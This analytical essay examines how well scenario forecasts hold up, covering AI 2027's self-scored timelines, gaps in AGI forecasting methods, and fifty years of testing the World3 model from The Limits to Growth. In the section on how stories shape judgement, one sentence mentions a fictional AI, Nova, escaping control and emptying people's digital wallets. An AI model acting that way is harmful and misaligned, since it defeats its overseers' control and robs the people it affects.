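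The AI 2027 team compared actual changes in measurable quantities with those predicted in its scenario, and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team later revised this to about 75%, and in 2026 to 70–90%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, so an event placed at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would slip to about May 2029. At 70–90%, it would fall between spring 2028 and early 2029.

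These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because the scenario involves feedback. If AI starts to speed up research a year late, progress will fall further behind the scenario for a while, even if every causal claim in it is right. Averages can also mislead. If one measure moves at full pace and another at 30%, the average is 65%, but a step that needs both will be held to the slower pace.

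Self-grading adds to the difficulty. The forecasters already knew the results when they chose which claims to count, how much weight to give each and how to treat vague ones. To their credit, they published a score well below 100%. A grade from outsiders who fixed the scoring rules before looking at the data would be more convincing. Even a fair score for 2025 would provide little evidence about the later, more dramatic parts of the story, since the first year mostly extends existing trends.

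Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and they regard such revisions as healthy. A scenario with a year in its title is harder to revise, and people may go on quoting the date after its lead author has changed his mind.

The five European scenarios date their stages, so they can also be roughly checked against events. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, which looks wrong so far. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work to 12 hours by February 2026. In Big AI, research moves 50% faster by early 2026. Take-off has the same gain by mid-2026 and a tripling in 2027. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is uncertain enough to fit both, so it can't yet distinguish between these two scenarios,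 which have very different outcomes.

### Gaps in the methods

In their review for RAND, an American research organisation, Sarma and colleagues found that the field has few ways to check its work. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly, and skill at forecasting short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce them. Tests of AI ability also quickly become less useful as developers optimise for them.

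Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving became a target for the industry, and Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A scenario that describes a race with China might likewise help cause one by persuading officials to start it. It might also alarm them into preventing the race, in which case the prediction would be wrong but would have been a useful warning.

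Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's prose, under human direction. The researchers corrected invented citations and overconfident claims, and saw no sign that the errors were biased in one direction. But they also advise that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Using those companies' products to draft a review of AI timelines is in some tension with that advice, even if the checking was thorough.

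Their main proposal is to use forecasts to organise scenarios and to attach triggers for reconsidering a plan. One trigger would be AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and another would be the automation of more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to observe, but AI companies hold the best data on the second and may be reluctant to share them.

### How a story changes judgement

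A detailed story can seem more likely than the bare event it contains. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving a reason for it.

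Diplomacy could have the same effect. A reader may doubt that the United States and China will agree to withhold their best models, but find such an agreement believable after Nova has escaped and emptied people's digital wallets.

The wording of a question alone can greatly change forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in one survey gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year gap.

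Writers can limit the damage by offering several futures without ranking them. The Government Office for Science doesn't say how likely its five scenarios are, and warns that the real future will combine elements of all of them. The Centre for Future Generations also says it isn't making predictions, yet one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely. It argues that existing AI can already change work and culture. This may be right, but the scenarios can't support that conclusion, because the centre chose them partly for being thought-provoking.

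Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* surveys tools for thinking about AI's future, drawn mainly from the humanities. Avin argues that none of them can reliably predict what will happen, but that they can widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer events surprise them, and provide a common language for discussing which futures to seek or avoid.

It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. The British scenarios are in regular demand across government, which shows that officials find them useful but not that the scenarios improve policy. Sarma and colleagues cite war games from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is good evidence that the way a future is framed affects decisions, but framing could make those decisions worse as easily as better.

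A government could go further with a randomized trial, giving a scenario set to half of its policy teams. Reviewers who don't know which teams had the set might then test every plan against both events from the scenarios and events that none of them contains. If the teams with scenarios did better on both kinds of events, they would have learned to prepare for surprises in general, and not only for the events in the set.

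## World3 and fifty years of checks

A trial with policy teams would test how scenarios affect their readers, but not whether the scenarios resemble the world. Researchers have been asking that second question about the World3 scenarios for half a century.

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the work. They used a computer model called World3 to produce 12 scenarios for 1900 to 2100, and concluded that if growth continued unchanged it would end within a century, most probably in a sudden fall in population and industry. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, shows that the world economy was still growing in 2000 in every scenario, contrary to critics' later claims that the book had predicted collapse by that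 year.

### Stocks, flows and delays

World3 uses system dynamics, a method developed by the engineer Jay Forrester that models a system using stocks, flows and delays. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of factories or the oil left in the ground. A flow changes a stock over time, as when investment adds factories and wear removes them. A delay separates a cause from its effect, so pollution may not shorten lives until decades after its release.

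The model has five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive its growth. More people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds capital. Limited farmland, shrinking resources and pollution work against both loops.

A model with only two stocks, capital and a resource, can produce overshoot and collapse. Suppose there are 100 units of capital and 1,000 of the resource. Some of the capital extracts the resource, and the rest works in industry. Every five years, each unit of capital in industry builds half a new unit and consumes one unit of the resource, while a quarter of all capital wears out. Extraction takes 5% of capital until half the resource is gone, and then the share rises in a straight line to 60% when a quarter of the resource is left.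 Those two points come from World3, and the other numbers are invented.

In the first step, 95 units of capital work in industry. They build 47.5 new units and 25 wear out, so capital grows to 122.5. The resource falls to 905. The table shows the later steps, and its last column repeats the calculation with 2,000 units of the resource.

| Year | Resource left | Share of capital needed for extraction | Total capital | Capital in industry | Capital in industry, resource doubled |
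|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 91% | 5% | 123 | 116 | 116 |
| 10 | 79% | 5% | 150 | 143 | 143 |
| 15 | 65% | 5% | 184 | 175 | 175 |
| 20 | 47% | 11% | 225 | 200 | 214 |
| 25 | 27% | 55% | 269 | 120 | 262 |
| 30 | 15% | 82% | 262 | 48 | 319 |
| 35 | 10% | 92% | 220 | 17 | 245 |

Industry peaks in year 20, when nearly half the resource is still in the ground. Total capital grows for another five years because of the investments made in year 20, but extraction takes up more than the entire increase. Doubling the resource delays the peak by only ten years, because an economy that grows by 22.5% every five years soon uses up the extra supply.

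### Four of the scenarios

The best-known scenario is the standard run, in which people go on behaving as they did from 1900 to 1970. In Turner's account of this run (*Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, 2014), resource extraction takes so much capital that industry can't replace its worn-out machines, and industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015. Farms then receive fewer inputs, and health services decline. Death rates rise from about 2020, and from about 2030 the population shrinks by roughly half a billion per decade.

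Three other scenarios change the assumptions:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | behaviour and policy stay as in 1900–1970 | collapse through scarce resources |
| Doubled resources | twice the original stock of non-renewable resources | collapse through pollution |
| Comprehensive technology | practically unlimited resources, 75% recycling, pollution cut to a quarter of its 1970 rate, doubled crop yields, birth control everywhere | collapse late in the 21st century |
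| Stabilised world | similar technology, two-child families, limits on industrial output, more spending on health and education | no collapse |

The doubled-resources scenario supports the team's main argument, which is that removing one limit lets growth continue until it reaches another.

### Thirty and forty years of data

The team had set World3's parameters using data up to 1970, so later data could be used to test the model. Turner collected figures for 1970 to 2000 on the eight variables plotted in the book. Some had no direct counterpart in official statistics, so he used substitutes, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere for pollution, and electricity use and literacy for services. He scaled most of these series to match the model's values in 1970.

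He measured fit partly by the normalised root mean square deviation (NRMSD), which is the typical gap between model and data as a share of the data's average:

NRMSD = √[Σ(model − data)² / N] / (Σ data / N).

If the data are 100, 110 and 120 and the model gives 105, 115 and 125, the NRMSD is 5/110, or 4.5%. The standard run's NRMSD was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. The table gives the gap between model and data in 2000, with a plus sign where the model was too high.

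| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources left | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
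| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run clearly fits best, though it gets population right partly by luck, because its birth and death rates are both too high. Its rates of change are also less accurate than its levels, with pollution growing 80% faster in 2000 than in the data. The row for resources does little to distinguish the scenarios, because Turner's estimates of the world's original fossil fuels range from 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules, which is wide enough to include all three.

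His 2014 update extended most of the series to about 2010, and the standard run again fit best. He suggested that the financial crisis might be an early sign of the collapse, with expensive oil as a contributing cause.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, got a different result with the model's 2004 version. She compared ten variables with all four scenarios, adding human welfare and the ecological footprint, a measure of human demands on nature. She counted a scenario as a closest fit for a variable if it matched at least as well as the others and stayed within set margins of error. Comprehensive technology was a closest fit for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised world for three. These counts add up to 20 because some scenarios tied. Two variables had no closest fit.

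### Why so many scenarios fitted

Herrington's ranking depends on small differences. In all four scenarios, population was within 11% of the data, industrial output per person within 19% and welfare within 4%. The scenarios share their equations and most of their history, and several of them barely differ before 2020. She often had to use the rate of change to choose between them, and she warns that one more year of data could change a result.

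The two-stock example shows why this happens. Up to year 15, industry is the same size with 1,000 units of the resource as with 2,000. In year 20 the gap is 7%, well inside the 20% margin that Herrington allowed, but in year 25 one economy is more than twice the size of the other. An observer who initially thought the two versions equally likely would still think so after 15 years of perfect data. A forecast of endless growth at the same rate would have fitted those 15 years equally well.

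Measuring the resource directly would settle the matter sooner, since in year 20 one version has 47% left and the other has 74%. But in the submitted version of her paper, Herrington treats the resource curves of the standard run and the doubled-resources scenario as identical because both start at 100%. That can't be right if the two economies consume similar amounts from stocks of different sizes. Still, correct curves might not have helped much, because the size of the original stock is so uncertain.

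Turner argues that a serious flaw in any part of World3 would have spread through its feedback loops and spoiled the fit elsewhere. This is a good argument for the parts that were already active, but it doesn't apply to those that had yet to have any effect. In the example, replacing the rising cost of extraction with any other curve would not change the first 15 years. Similarly, World3 assumes that pollution shortens average life expectancy by 10% when it reaches 40 times its 1970 level, but Turner's measure of pollution had reached only 2.7 times the 1970 level by 2000.

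He later tried a more direct test, using the amount of energy oil producers obtain for each unit of energy they use. Recent estimates of 10 to 20 imply that extraction takes about 5–10% of capital, close to what World3 assumes when half the resource is left. Checking a mechanism this way is better than checking only its results. But these estimates come from the beginning of the cost curve, and the collapse depends on the steep part, where extraction's share of capital reaches 50% with 30% of the resource remaining.

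The score for the first year of AI 2027 has the same weakness. Data from before a break can test the assumptions behind it only if those assumptions already have a measurable effect.

World3's turning points have been a harder test. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reports that the main scenario in the team's 1992 update had food per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40% over three decades. Turner's data show food per person still rising slightly around 2010. A peak at least 16 years late is more than a small timing error, although the team had always said that its graphs did not predict values for particular years.

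### Fitting the model again

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted 35 of World3's parameters to fit eight data series, most of them covering 50 years. A program tried many values for one parameter at a time, kept whichever gave the lowest weighted normalized root-mean-square deviation (NRMSD) from the data, and repeated this until the improvements became small.

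The overall error fell by 18%, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272 in the new version. The doubled-resources scenario had an error of 0.347. The new version still ends in overshoot and collapse. Scarce resources cause the collapse, which starts between 2024 and 2030, and pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

The improvement was uneven. Errors fell for industry, services and pollution, but doubled for human welfare and rose slightly for food and resources. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth instead of levels for food, and the typical error was about as large as the average growth rate in all three versions. Some of the new parameter values are also hard to believe. The share of the potential workforce that works rose from 0.75 to 1.02, which would require more workers than there are people available to work.

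The model had now been fitted to the data, so the better fit doesn't count as validation. With 35 adjustable parameters, several different combinations can fit almost equally well. The amount of resources in the fitted model also depended on the search's starting value. A search that started from the standard run's value ended slightly below it, and one that started from double that value ended between the two. This amount helps determine whether scarcity or pollution causes the collapse, so the fit is weak evidence about the cause.

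Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the model's relationships hold only while its variables are rising, because a society in crisis would reorganise itself. They found slowing growth in industrial production but no visible turning point, although the original standard run showed a sharp fall from about 2015. They point to declines in welfare from 2019 and a higher death rate in 2020, but these coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, and World3 can't represent short-term shocks of that kind.

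### Prices, substitution and technology

The most persistent criticism of World3 is that it underestimates how people respond to scarcity. In *Models of Doom* (1973), Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex argued that it understated what technology could do. They also found that it could not run backwards from the present to reproduce the past. Turner replies that a model doesn't need to do this to run forwards properly. He is right, since many processes leave no trace of how they began, just as an empty bath doesn't show how much water it once held.

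Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, had first attacked Forrester's earlier world model in a 1973 paper. According to Bardi, a defender of the Meadows team, the paper called the method "measurements without data". Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) responded in *The debate on World dynamics*. Turner objects that Nordhaus judges single equations without the feedback around them. This can be a mistake, because one equation might have births rise with income while another has them fall as education spreads, and figures for rich and poor countries would show only the combined effect. However, Turner's objection does not answer Nordhaus's main economic point.

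When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it, find more or substitute something else. In Nordhaus's alternative model, output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources, with the resources' share set at 10%. If that share stays constant, halving the supply of resources reduces output by only about 7% (0.5^0.1 ≈ 0.93), whereas the same cut would halve output if production needed resources in fixed proportions.

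The result depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. Nordhaus's own analysis implies that if substitution is difficult, the share of the slowest-growing input rises towards 100%. At a share of 50%, halving the supply would reduce output by 29%. Models of rapid AI progress likewise depend on how easily other inputs can replace computing power. If AI multiplies the number of researchers by ten while computing power stays fixed, research might speed up about threefold if each input has a constant share of 50% (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2), or not at all if the two are needed in fixed proportions.

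Turner defends World3's lack of prices by saying that the Meadows team based the model's equations on how economies had responded to scarcity, so the effect of prices was already included. This is reasonable for the conditions in the historical data, but people may respond quite differently to far more severe shortages. Herrington adds that prices still leave out much of the social cost of pollution and depletion, and that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.5% of world output. Nordhaus largely agrees about pollution. He thinks taxes could deal with it cheaply but that legislators have resisted them, and he counts a lack of political will among the real limits to growth.

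The assumed rate of technical progress matters at least as much as prices. Suppose technology reduces the resource needed per unit of industrial capital in the two-stock example by 4% a year. Industry then peaks at 270 in year 30 and takes another 20 years to fall by half. If the rate is 8% instead, the same equations produce an economy that grows forever without using up half the resource.

World3 is similarly sensitive to its assumptions. In 2004, when the Meadows team assumed faster technical progress, the comprehensive-technology scenario changed from a late collapse to a moderate decline. The team replied to its critics that even very optimistic technology could not prevent a decline without changes in what society values. It also reported that overshoot and collapse had been by far the most frequent outcome in thousands of runs. But the share of runs that collapse depends on which assumptions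 the team chose to try, so it isn't the probability of collapse.

Critics have also claimed that small changes remove the collapse. According to Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, changing three parameters by 10% is enough. Turner repeated this test and found that the changes only delayed the collapse. Industrial output per person stayed level for decades and then fell. In another test, he kept extraction costs low until only about a tenth of the resource was left. This delayed the collapse by one or two decades and made it steeper.

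These tests support the team's claim that the general pattern is robust, but a delay of decades matters to anyone making plans. Timing is a bigger problem for models of transformative AI, because they have to account for how the pace of technical progress will change once AI does the research, whereas in World3 that pace is largely an assumption.

### One world and one resource

World3 combines all non-renewable resources in one stock and all lasting pollutants in another. Turner explains that this leaves open whether the limit depends on the total amount of resources, as it would if materials could easily replace one another, or on the scarcest one. For his comparison, he treated metals as unlimited and fossil fuels as interchangeable, but he concedes that other fuels may not replace oil in transport.

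The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Herrington compared the pollution variable with carbon dioxide and discarded plastic. In the standard run, the variable was 20% too low by one measure and 59% too high by the other. The same problem would arise in a model with a single variable for AI capability, since in 2026 forecasters got very different impressions of capability from benchmark results and from records of real work.

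People can disagree even about what a variable means. The 1992 update proposed a sustainable industrial output of $350 per person and said this was roughly equal to South Korea's. Nordhaus objected that South Korea's output per person was $7,190. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods at 1968 prices. Nordhaus converted the figure and still thought it was far too low, and he could not find such a variable in the model.

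World3 also has no countries, so it can't represent a shortage that ruins one region while another prospers, or a war over the remaining resources. Nebel and colleagues point to a newer model, Earth4All, which adds regions and a measure of social tension. Work with Earth4All no longer concentrates on scenarios with sharp declines. In the worse of its two main scenarios, wellbeing falls gradually as climate damage and social tension increase.
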